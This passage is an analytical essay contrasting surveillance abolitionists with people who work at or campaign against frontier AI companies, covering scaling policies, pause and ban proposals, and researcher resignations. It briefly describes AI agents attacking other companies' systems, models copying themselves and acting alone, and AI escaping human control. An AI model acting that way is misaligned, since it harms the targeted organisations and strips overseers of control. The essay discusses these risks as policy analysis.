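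Rahman and McQuade similarly write that if campaigners do use legislation, it should ban forms of surveillance outright. They criticised a 2020 bill in Congress to halt federal use of face recognition because it also described the audits and minimum accuracy rates that would allow its use to resume. The Carceral Tech Resistance Network's *practice // community commitments* (2020) goes further and demands that every later version of a discontinued programme end too.

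Community Resource Hub's *Take Back Tech* gives local organisers less definite advice. It notes that some groups seek bans, some think regulating the technology tacitly accepts it, and others push for regulation to reduce harm. The toolkit leaves each group to judge what it can win.

### Refusing AI and building with it

Abolitionists also disagree about whether to make technology of their own. One argument for refusal is Jonnie Penn's proposal for "algorithmic silence", a call to "decomputerize" in the collection *Technology Ethics in Action*. The Carceral Tech Resistance Network is wary even of research, because cataloguing people resembles what the police do. Yet it kept archives of police technology and trained organisers to use the archives.

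Opponents of surveillance have built some effective tools. Will Freeman created DeFlock, a website where volunteers map automated licence-plate readers, cameras that record the location of every passing vehicle. The volunteers have located tens of thousands of them, according to *We’re Fighting Mass Surveillance Tech — and Winning* (Maass, 2026). The Los Angeles coalition publishes police officers' photographs and other public records on a site called Watch the Watchers. Most of the network's objection doesn't apply to these projects because they collect data about officers and cameras rather than the people they watch.

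In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) want to adapt a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, for people who practise restorative and transformative justice. These practitioners often bring together the person who did harm and those who suffered it, and try to repair the damage without punishment. The researchers interviewed nine practitioners from across the United States with nearly 100 years of experience between them. Six later joined a "dreaming session", in which small groups imagined tools that could help them mediate an invented conflict.

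The practitioners wanted help with agendas, educational material, background research and statistics for funders, who ask how many people a project has helped. From the interviews the team drew six principles, such as "Violence creates more violence", and turned them into questions for judging a model's answers. These include whether the answer avoids words like "punishment" and "should", and whether it recognises when the criminal legal system would make things worse. The team planned to give several commercial models the same prompts ten times each and have annotators compare the answers. It had not yet run those tests when it published, so the paper is evidence of what practitioners want, but not of whether a model can provide it.

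Some of the requests would worry the network. Practitioners suggested using software to transcribe sessions and analyse the speakers' tone. A prosecutor would want a transcript in which someone admits to an assault, and the list of uses does not address this danger. Using commercial models also makes the practitioners dependent on large companies, though the team plans to choose the simplest model that meets the community's needs.

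Benjamin's work allows for building technology. In *Towards an Abolitionist AI*, Earl (2021) lists tools from her work, including audits of algorithms, software that intercepts racist abuse and design led by marginalised people. Reformers would recognise much of this list. Earl also calculated that half of the roughly $15 million in computing research awards at Howard University, a historically Black institution, in 2020 came from defence grants, while 1% went to work on online abuse of Black people.

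### Outlawing the trade in predictions

Privacy campaigners also make an abolitionist argument against surveillance by companies. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, argues that internet companies collect far more data about people than they need to run their services. They use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell those predictions to advertisers and others who want to influence them. Consent forms and data ownership rules leave this trade in place. Zuboff wants lawmakers to outlaw markets in predictions of human behaviour, as they have outlawed markets in human organs and in slaves.

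Campaigners turned part of this into a demand to ban surveillance advertising, which tracks people to choose which advertisements they see. A coalition of American groups launched a campaign in 2021, and three Democrats introduced the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act in Congress in January 2022. The bill, which did not pass, would still have let advertisers match an advertisement to the page it appeared on. Campaigners also pressed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to act. Common Dreams' *Until FTC Acts, No One Is Safe* (2021) covers a parallel demand that the agency ban corporate face surveillance. The FTC began work on rules for commercial surveillance in 2022 but never completed them.

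The campaign won more in Europe. Some members of the European Parliament wanted to end tracking-based advertising. The Digital Services Act of 2022 instead banned online platforms from using profiles to target advertisements at children, or at anyone based on sensitive data such as religion, health or sexuality. In 2024, after civil society groups complained under the Act, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target European users by the LinkedIn groups they had joined. Other tracking-based advertising continues. For example, a company can still profile an adult who reads about running shoes.

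Police abolitionists have reason to be cautious about Zuboff's argument because it relies on the state to close the market. The Los Angeles coalition calls privacy a "privileged notion" that is too narrow to cover the harm its members suffer. But advertising also shows what banning one practice can do without abolishing an entire institution first. The European rules are definite enough for regulators to enforce, and businesses can still advertise in other ways.

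### Replacements, votes and victims

When police ask what would replace face recognition, abolitionists question the need for a replacement. Rampant argues that people in a mental health crisis often have nobody but the police to call because governments cut the services that could have helped, and that community crisis teams would do better. Organisers quoted in *An Abolitionist Horizon for (Police) Reform* object more broadly that the state funds police and prisons over housing, health care and schools. Better public services are a good answer for emergencies and for preventing crime. They are less help to a detective who has a blurred video of a shooting and would otherwise have to rely on witnesses, who have their own biases. Without face recognition, some crimes would go unsolved, and abolitionists seldom estimate how many.

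They also lack votes. Khan and White reply that laws that do not challenge police power are always easy to pass, and that majority support proves little, since most white Americans once approved of segregation. That is a sound point about justice, but it does not show how a campaign can win a majority. Opponents often have to work city by city. Vice's *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren’t More Cities Banning It?* describes how opponents in New Orleans had to persuade one councillor that surveillance would not stop illegal rubbish dumping in her district.

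Campaigners have achieved more than the number of laws passed suggests. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, says dozens of cities have cancelled contracts with Flock Safety, a maker of licence-plate readers, which a council can do without passing a law. But 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, found in 2026 that few actions against Flock had led to legal changes, so a new council could undo many of these victories by signing a new contract. Police can also avoid the budget vote. *“Free” Surveillance Tech Still Comes At A High And Dangerous Cost* (Hamid, 2026) describes companies, federal agencies and rich donors giving departments equipment that bypasses local oversight.

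The hardest objection concerns victims of crime, many of whom live in the neighbourhoods that abolitionists want to protect. Some abolitionists dispute that police reduce crime, as Current Affairs' *Why ‘Crime’ Isn’t the Question and Police Aren’t the Answer* (2020) does. But the economist Aaron Chalfin and colleagues estimated in 2022 that larger police forces prevent homicides in American cities, with a bigger benefit per head for Black residents, though they also make more arrests for minor offences. They studied the number of officers, so their finding does not show that any particular surveillance tool saves lives.

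A better abolitionist reply is that people harmed by police are victims too. Inquest reports that Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in front of her two daughters after a false face recognition match. She had contractions in the holding cell, and prosecutors dropped the case a month later. Another reply comes from Hamid and Kuo (2022), who argue in *Towards Collective Safety* that institutions offer policing to people at risk of online abuse as their only workable remedy, so a victim's request for police help may be weak evidence of what they would have chosen if they had other options.

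Chantal Forrest's father went to jail after she and her sister, as small children, innocently gave his real name to an officer. In *Public Safety is a Social Good* (Forrest, 2025), she nevertheless argues that simple binaries do not help, and that broad social democratic reforms would do most to reduce police brutality. Restorative justice offers some victims an alternative to prosecution, but it requires that the person who harmed them be known and willing to take part. If the attacker is a stranger on a blurred video, someone would first have to find him.

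## The case for working with AI companies on safety

Police already have face recognition, but the AI that frontier companies are trying to build does not exist yet. They want it to do most of what people can do, and some aim for superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Some of the people most afraid of this have taken jobs at the companies. They worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and becomes too powerful for anyone to correct, and about someone using AI to make a biological weapon. They work there because they expect the companies to keep building with or without them.

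### If a careful company stops

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, and later joined Anthropic. He argues that many people in the industry do not believe in the danger and do not want to slow down. If Anthropic withdrew, in his view, its rivals would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and could hire people who want to work at the frontier. The danger would remain, and one of the more cautious companies would have lost its influence over it.

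If every company reasons like this, they all keep racing even though they would all be safer if they stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and some philosophers think that people caught in one should act as they want everyone in their position to act. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that this principle only helps if the other companies would make the same choice for the same reasons, and that some of them plan to go ahead whatever anyone else does. His reply is a good reason for one company not to stop alone, but it isn't an argument against a government or treaty stopping all of them, which he supports.

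### Access, and who gets the job instead

Safety researchers inside a company can study models before release, while outsiders often have to wait for the finished product. Insiders also have more computing power and know the people who decide when to release a model. Their warnings may be more credible too, because a company has an obvious reason not to exaggerate evidence against its own product.

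Another argument for joining a safety team is that if a worried applicant turns down a place, the company will hire someone else, who may be less worried. But engineers who make models more powerful can also tell themselves that someone else would do the work. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, rejects that excuse in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It points out that a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so each recruit adds to the total work done. And most people think it is wrong to do something harmful even if someone else would have done it.

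The argument that someone else would take the job anyway applies to useful work as well as harmful work. If the next candidate would do the job 90% as well, taking it makes little difference in either case. The case for taking a job is most convincing when the next candidate would make different decisions, for example about whether a worrying test result should delay a release. It is much weaker for a programmer whose replacement would write similar code.

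80,000 Hours also quotes an anonymous adviser who argued that one more person working on AI capabilities hardly matters. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so the adviser reasoned that another researcher would add only one part in 6,000. Someone who took such a job could learn a lot and later do more for safety. But many researchers at NeurIPS work on problems far from the most powerful models, so a recruit at a frontier company could matter more than that. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical work.

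### How a scaling policy works

Insiders' main attempt to restrain a whole company is the scaling policy. The idea came largely from the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy under which a company decides in advance which abilities would be too dangerous for its current protections, tests for them, and halts if it finds them before it has better protections.

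Suppose tests show that a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The company would need to keep users from getting this help, by training the model to refuse or by monitoring and restricting its use. It would also need security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could remove the restrictions. If it couldn't prevent misuse, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to lock down the weights as well as it could and develop no more models with that ability until its security improved. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a company was keeping its promises.

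Anthropic (2023) published the first policy of this kind that September. The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by an AI model. It modeled its levels loosely on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | No special measures |
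| ASL-2 (its models in 2023) | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to be much use | Test for ASL-3 abilities, train models to refuse harmful requests, guard against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of copying itself and acting alone | Make theft unlikely for criminals and costly for states; release only after expert testers find no catastrophic risk |
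| ASL-4 | Left undefined | Define it before training any ASL-3 model |

A model would count as ASL-3 for autonomy if it completed half of a set of tasks, such as those needed to gather resources and survive without human help. Because a model can gain abilities after a company finishes training it, testers had to allow for later improvements that cost less than 1% of the original training. Anthropic promised to pause development whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but dropped that promise in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

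Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring frontier companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's policy also pushed it to build filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, which it introduced in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections.

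This is Anthropic's own assessment, but the order of events supports it. 80,000 Hours also thinks the first policy influenced the other two companies. Government proposals were already moving in the same direction in 2023, so Anthropic probably deserves only part of the credit. The requirements it describes are also weaker than the original idea, because publishing a plan is much easier than stopping work when the plan fails.

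Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together, but the test results were not clear enough. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies might have settled the question, but by the time researchers finished them, Anthropic had more powerful models.

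### Whether a scaling policy is a kind of pause

Many campaigners in 2023 wanted a pause in AI development. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued that such policies were already a good way to get one. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to put that condition into scaling policies. He thought companies would agree to this more readily than to an immediate pause, because they would be giving up possible future profits instead of present ones. Once most companies had signed up, he argued, governments would find it easier to force the rest to follow.

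Hubinger's plan depended on two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and he thought researchers could do this reliably with careful work. A safety evaluation measures whether the model would try, which nobody yet knew how to do reliably. He wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap for safety evaluations. A company whose model might be able to seize power would have to pause, indefinitely if necessary, until researchers developed those evaluations, probably by learning to understand the model's inner workings.

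Karnofsky went further in *We're not ready* (2023), writing that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at between 10% and 90% if companies soon developed sufficiently advanced AI in the current way. But he feared that campaigners would get only part of what they wanted, such as a ban on large training runs that might leave companies free to make better chips and software, which they could combine in a sudden leap when the ban ended. He thought scaling policies could win support even from people who considered the danger remote, because they could agree to stop under conditions they never expected to see. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

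Simeon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, thought companies were ignoring what other dangerous industries had learned. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), he pointed out that nuclear regulators in the United States require reactor designs to keep the expected rate of core damage to one in 10,000 years. Anthropic used the word "unlikely" without a number, and Campos wrote that one in ten and one in a thousand are very different risks when the outcome is a catastrophe. When he informally surveyed forecasters and safety researchers about ASL-3 systems, some put the yearly chance of human extinction above 1%. This supported his point that people could read the same policy and imagine very different levels of danger. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* also asked companies for risk thresholds that outsiders could verify.

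Campos objected most strongly to what he called the "white knight clause", in which METR suggested that a company might continue past its limits if its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its board, its employees and the state that its work was no longer safe. Campos replied that every company believes it is one of the good ones. Anthropic included only a weaker version of the clause, but he thought any such exception would destroy the commitment. He wanted companies to rename the policies "voluntary safety commitments" so that politicians would not mistake them for adequate regulation.

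A reply beneath his essay agreed that the policies were inadequate but argued that weak rules now would make stronger ones easier to pass later. Campaigners have a similar disagreement about police oversight laws, disputing whether a partial rule builds towards abolition or gives the system official approval. Some supporters of scaling policies also thought they were not enough. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary commitments could not replace regulation, and both Hubinger and Karnofsky wanted governments to adopt stricter rules.

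The part of their plan that relied on government fell short. By early 2025 a reader was telling Hubinger that binding American rules looked unlikely to arrive in time. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky later argued for the 2026 changes to Anthropic's policy and now considers the earlier hard commitments a mistake. Campos was right that competition would defeat a voluntary promise to stop, and Hubinger was right that governments would borrow from the policies, though so far they have mostly adopted the paperwork requirements.

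### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team studying how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. He thinks a model could cause a disaster by following badly written instructions, though he gives some weight to the objection that the most dangerous AI would ignore any such document. He also expected to learn how companies work after years of writing about them from outside.

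He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it, though he admits that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. He also thinks a person can do good work inside a harmful institution, so his decision does not depend entirely on his opinion of the company. He is wary of any argument for Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing when that would badly hurt its business.

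Critics also argue that people who want to restrain AI companies should do so from outside, since the companies will resist. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important. But he thinks a pause mostly gives safety research more time, so somebody has to do that research, and companies can help the case for restraint by sharing evidence of danger. He has a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, and he mostly accepts that he is making this worse.

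To protect his independence, he also negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there. He regards losing the ability to write publicly as a strong reason to leave, and he plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to quit. He accepts that colleagues and company shares could still change his views.

Carlsmith then concedes several points that an opponent of the company could quote. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the best available plan is to get lucky or to have AI solve the problem. He writes that a wiser world would not let any company try. One reader complained that the essay was a full justification for refusing the job.

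Carlsmith's conclusion still follows if other companies will continue regardless and if he can do more good at Anthropic than elsewhere. The first condition depends on politics, and outsiders can't easily check the second. The essay is weakest on when the company should stop. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race, but the essay doesn't list the circumstances that would justify it, which a reader asked about. A scaling policy is at least an attempt to specify the warning signs in advance.

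### Whether insiders should speak out

Opponents of AI companies often ask the companies' employees to say publicly that the race should stop. Company researchers gave very different answers in a 2025 online discussion. One, who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, called the world's approach to AI reckless and said that a global moratorium lasting decades would probably be an improvement. The researcher stayed because Anthropic's influence seemed worth having, but would probably have quit if many people at rival companies had felt the same way. An OpenAI employee thought disaster was very unlikely in the next few decades and opposed a general pause, but did not oppose a ban on dangerous superintelligence.

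A safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave the fullest defence of staying quiet. The researcher thought a ban had little chance of passing and that publicly supporting one would either go unnoticed or damage the researcher's influence inside the company. Famous scientists were already warning about AI, so the researcher thought a few dozen more names would add little and an internal memo might do more. The researcher also said that large companies let employees speak to journalists only if they trust those employees not to cause embarrassing headlines, and that some insist on approving podcast recordings before release.

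A campaigner for a halt replied that politicians look to company scientists to judge how serious the danger is, and are reassured when those scientists seem calm. Even a dozen respected employees speaking out might make it easier for their colleagues to do the same. Neither side had much evidence about what would happen if employees spoke out. But a researcher who stays quiet to keep influence needs to use it at some point, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that happens.

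### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about these jobs. In June 2023, its article *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* listed the chance to shape a company's approach as an advantage and said that many roles could do a lot to reduce risk. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that events over the following year had made the organisation more concerned. The current version, which dates mainly from August 2024, refers to "some roles" instead of many and advises against taking a job mainly to change the company's culture.

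Its overall verdict is "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety research, security and policy, but advises readers to avoid most others, including sales, fundraising and making models more powerful, unless they have great confidence in the company. It advises people who do join to keep friends outside the company and remain able to afford to leave. The organisation discloses in a note that it has an interest of its own, since Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president.

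In 2024, *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argued that 80,000 Hours was giving free help to a reckless company. The person who ran the board replied that it did not endorse employers and now listed only security and direct safety work at OpenAI. The board lists 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security.

The organisation has also been encouraging people to act from outside the companies. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) suggests that the public as a whole could probably have a larger effect than the AI companies. He argues that the US government could easily stop the race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, because the work needs a few thousand experts and extremely expensive machines. If he is right, the companies can keep building only as long as governments let them, which weakens the main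 reason for joining one.

### How far this is like reform

Like police reformers, researchers who join AI companies prefer partial protection now to complete protection that may never come. But many of them, unlike the reformers, are unwilling to let the institution continue as it is. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both want, or have wanted, a worldwide halt to AI development until the technology is much safer. Mariame Kaba's test is to look at a person's long-term goal, and by that test they have something in common with abolitionists, though they would let development resume.

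Safety researchers at AI companies also help to build the technology they fear, which most surveillance reformers do not. The Gender Shades audit measured errors in products that companies were already selling. To match Carlsmith's choice, an auditor would have had to help design the next product. The nearest parallel is the abolitionist argument that police will use more accurate software more often. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of making AI models safer, trains them on people's ratings of their answers. It made models easier to control and also much more useful, and 80,000 Hours concedes that it has arguably sped up the whole field. If safety researchers are wrong that the safety gains outweigh this acceleration, their work will have brought forward the danger it was supposed to prevent.

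## The case for opposing AI companies

People who oppose the AI companies believe safety researchers have already made that mistake. In their view, the companies have gained skilled staff and a reputation for caution from people who fear the technology, and have barely slowed down in return. Opponents therefore try to stop the companies from outside, by persuading voters and governments. They disagree about what to stop and what would have to happen before it could start again.

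### What the opponents want

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group active in more than 15 countries, proposes a worldwide pause on training the most powerful models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, wants a treaty between the United States and China to halt progress towards it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the draft's fifteen articles.

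Other campaigners want a ban on superintelligence itself. Hinton and Bengio, two founders of modern AI, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, and it had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew up a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament in September 2026. The bill would create new criminal offences and require the government to seek a global ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In the US Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, combines a ban with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. Stop AI, a civil disobedience group that targets companies in San Francisco, wants a permanent end to AI that is smarter than people.

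| Who | What would stop | When it could start again |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | When developers can guarantee that they are safe and they are under democratic control |
| MIRI | Training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and research leading towards superintelligence | When the United States and China agree to change the rules |
| Signatories of the 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | When there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe, and strong public support |
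| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | Superintelligence: never. Other AI: when a new federal agency has rules in place |
| Stop AI | All general-purpose models at or above GPT-4's level | Never |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 such models. PauseAI would limit training to 10²⁵ calculations, and MIRI to a tenth of that. Either limit would prevent companies from training successors to the models they now sell, although MIRI's researchers want people to keep access to current AI.

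Stop AI wants to destroy existing models above GPT-4's level and eventually lower the limit on training to 10¹² calculations. A modern laptop can do that many in under a minute, so the rule would outlaw nearly every neural network, including the specialised tools that Stop AI says it wants to allow. The group justifies the figure by comparing it with the speed of IBM's Watson computer, so it seems to have confused calculations per second with the total needed for training.

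A ban on superintelligence can also cover more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's definition includes AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The ban might therefore apply to a model already on sale. Supporters of a campaign can also be agreeing to less than its headline suggests. More than 100 British parliamentarians back ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, and that is much easier to agree to than a ban.

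Opponents also disagree about when to stop. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposes a treaty under which countries would halt unsafe training only when government AI safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control. This is close to a scaling policy with the force of law, and it would let researchers study more advanced models before the halt. MIRI's Aaron Scher replies in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that nobody knows where the dangerous line is, so it is safer to stop soon. Governments may also need years to agree on a halt, so waiting for the last safe moment is risky.

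### What companies gain from safety researchers

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US (a separate organisation from PauseAI), made an early case for opposition in 2023. She had worked in animal advocacy, where some groups negotiate with meat companies and others protest against them. AI safety had many negotiators and almost no protesters. She thought this was largely an accident of history, because few voters or politicians took the danger seriously before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

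Elmore thinks that safety researchers who work at AI companies confuse the public, because people do not expect someone who fears a technology to help build it and may conclude that the danger is small or that the researchers are insincere. She also worries that people who depend on the companies for pay or access will adopt the companies' assumptions, such as the belief that only those building advanced AI can learn to make it safe. She predicted that these people would get much less influence in return than they hoped, since the companies did not need them.

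Anthropic's record partly supports Elmore, since the company dropped its promise to pause. But its scaling policy also led it to build filters against dangerous requests, which an outside campaign might not have achieved. Her claim about public confusion rests mainly on her own experience of talking to people.

Opponents can accept that insiders mean well and still think competition will defeat their efforts. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that every frontier company invests too little in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic partly because he expected the race to continue without him. He and Benton describe much the same race but disagree about whether a person can do more about it from inside or outside a company.

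### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon brought this argument to a far larger audience when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He left two months before his company shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Forlini (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views within two days.

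Coxon's statement, reprinted in full in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take and argued that anyone rushing to make superintelligence safe needed extraordinary confidence that no better path existed.

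Coxon was more hopeful about cooperation than the headlines suggested. He thought recent incidents in which AI agents had attacked other companies' systems made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down. He also thought preventing a global race might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He did not call the safety work at either company fake. His complaint, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was that the work was inadequate for the pressure it was under.

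Forlini criticised Coxon for frightening the public without telling people what to do. Coxon's post does little for readers who do not work in AI, because it ends by asking company researchers whether they should keep their heads down or call for different conditions. His example is also less useful to safety researchers than it may look, because he had worked on making models more capable, a job that 80,000 Hours already advised most people to avoid.

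### Whether insiders hide their views

Three years earlier, Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signs as Gabe had written an essay accusing insiders of staying silent. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately wanted development to stop but publicly supported measures that seemed achievable. They called this lying, even when each public statement was true, because it predictably left others with a false belief. They said it also hurt their own campaign, because the people they lobbied told them that most of the field disagreed with a halt. They also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used his company's scaling policy to make a moratorium look extreme.

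One reader replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if that is all they expect to win. This is a good defence of compromise, but not of hiding the preference for $20. Holden Karnofsky was open about his preference when he supported scaling policies in 2023, writing publicly that he would pause AI immediately if he could. Another reader doubted that most safety researchers secretly wanted a halt. If that reader was right, Leahy and Gabe had mistaken disagreement for dishonesty.

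Leahy and Gabe had a better case against company leaders. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. When a senator asked him about this at a hearing in May 2023, he talked about jobs. Another witness pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then spoke of causing "significant harm to the world" but, as one of the essay's readers noted, still did not mention extinction.

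By September 2026 some insiders had become much more open about the risks. Responding to Coxon, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

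Leahy and Gabe predicted that this kind of openness would help people coordinate and so buy time. The early results are mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training to investigate the incidents, partly in response to employees' concerns. But on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Even so, Hubinger and Marks spoke publicly and kept their jobs, which some researchers had thought would be difficult.

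### Asking the public

Elmore believed that the AI safety movement had neglected ordinary voters, many of whom already agreed with it. In a 2023 YouGov poll, between 58% and 61% of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording, and a second survey put support at 51%. She thought "pause" was a better slogan than "regulate" because AI can be regulated in many conflicting ways, while a pause is a simple demand that is hard to misinterpret in a harmful way. She also wanted to shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that their models were safe before building them.

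Elmore thought pressure could help even if it never produced a pause. Companies facing an angry public might welcome outside testers they could otherwise turn away. Even a requirement to list a project's possible effects can cause long delays. American federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment of a large project, and she thought a similar delay would be extremely valuable if dangerous AI was about five years away.

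PauseAI has since tried to turn public opinion into pressure on politicians. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes recall that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them she agreed with them but needed more public support before she could act. They think a politician like her has little reason to fight a rich industry if no voters write to her about AI. A pause would also need support from experts and several major governments, and a detailed plan ready to use. PauseAI wants to organise the voters and be ready when a crisis makes politicians willing to act.

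Few people have organised so far. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years, and the largest AI safety protest it knew of drew 300 people. Polls measure how many people agree with a pause, but politicians also want to know how many would change their vote over it. Elmore also worried that if one party adopted the cause, the other would turn against it. That may now be happening in the United States, where the most prominent bill comes from the left and Republicans control Congress.

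### Bengio's appeal, and what happens if careful people leave

The day after Coxon resigned, Booth (2026) published *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, an interview in which Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable. A month later, Yoshua Bengio quoted that passage in an open letter to company researchers, many of whom he had trained or influenced, and asked those who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies (Bengio, 2026).

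Bengio admitted that he had ignored colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, and he suspected that some of his readers were reasoning the same way. He conceded that there were "real reasons to continue" at the companies, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thought safety work there was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of shipping the next model.

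If Bengio persuades only the most careful people, the companies will be left with less careful ones. He answers that safety researchers can do more good elsewhere, such as at LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His letter is therefore partly an attempt to recruit researchers. LawZero is also developing AI, though without shareholders, so the letter is not a call to halt development.

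Coxon's resignation is evidence for both sides. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Coxon's warning stood out partly because Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed much of it. If they had already left, readers might more easily have dismissed all three as disgruntled former employees. But staying adds this credibility only when people are prepared to speak. Bengio's appeal is also more persuasive for researchers who make models more powerful, because they are hard to replace and a company that lost many of them at once would probably slow down.

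### If rivals and China continue

Opponents mostly accept that one company or country would achieve little by stopping alone. PauseAI thinks the United States should act now, since nearly all the leading companies are there. But it does not expect any country to give up its advantage for long unless others do the same, so it wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty. Carlsmith also supports an international halt, so on this point he and the opponents disagree mainly about what to do until one exists.

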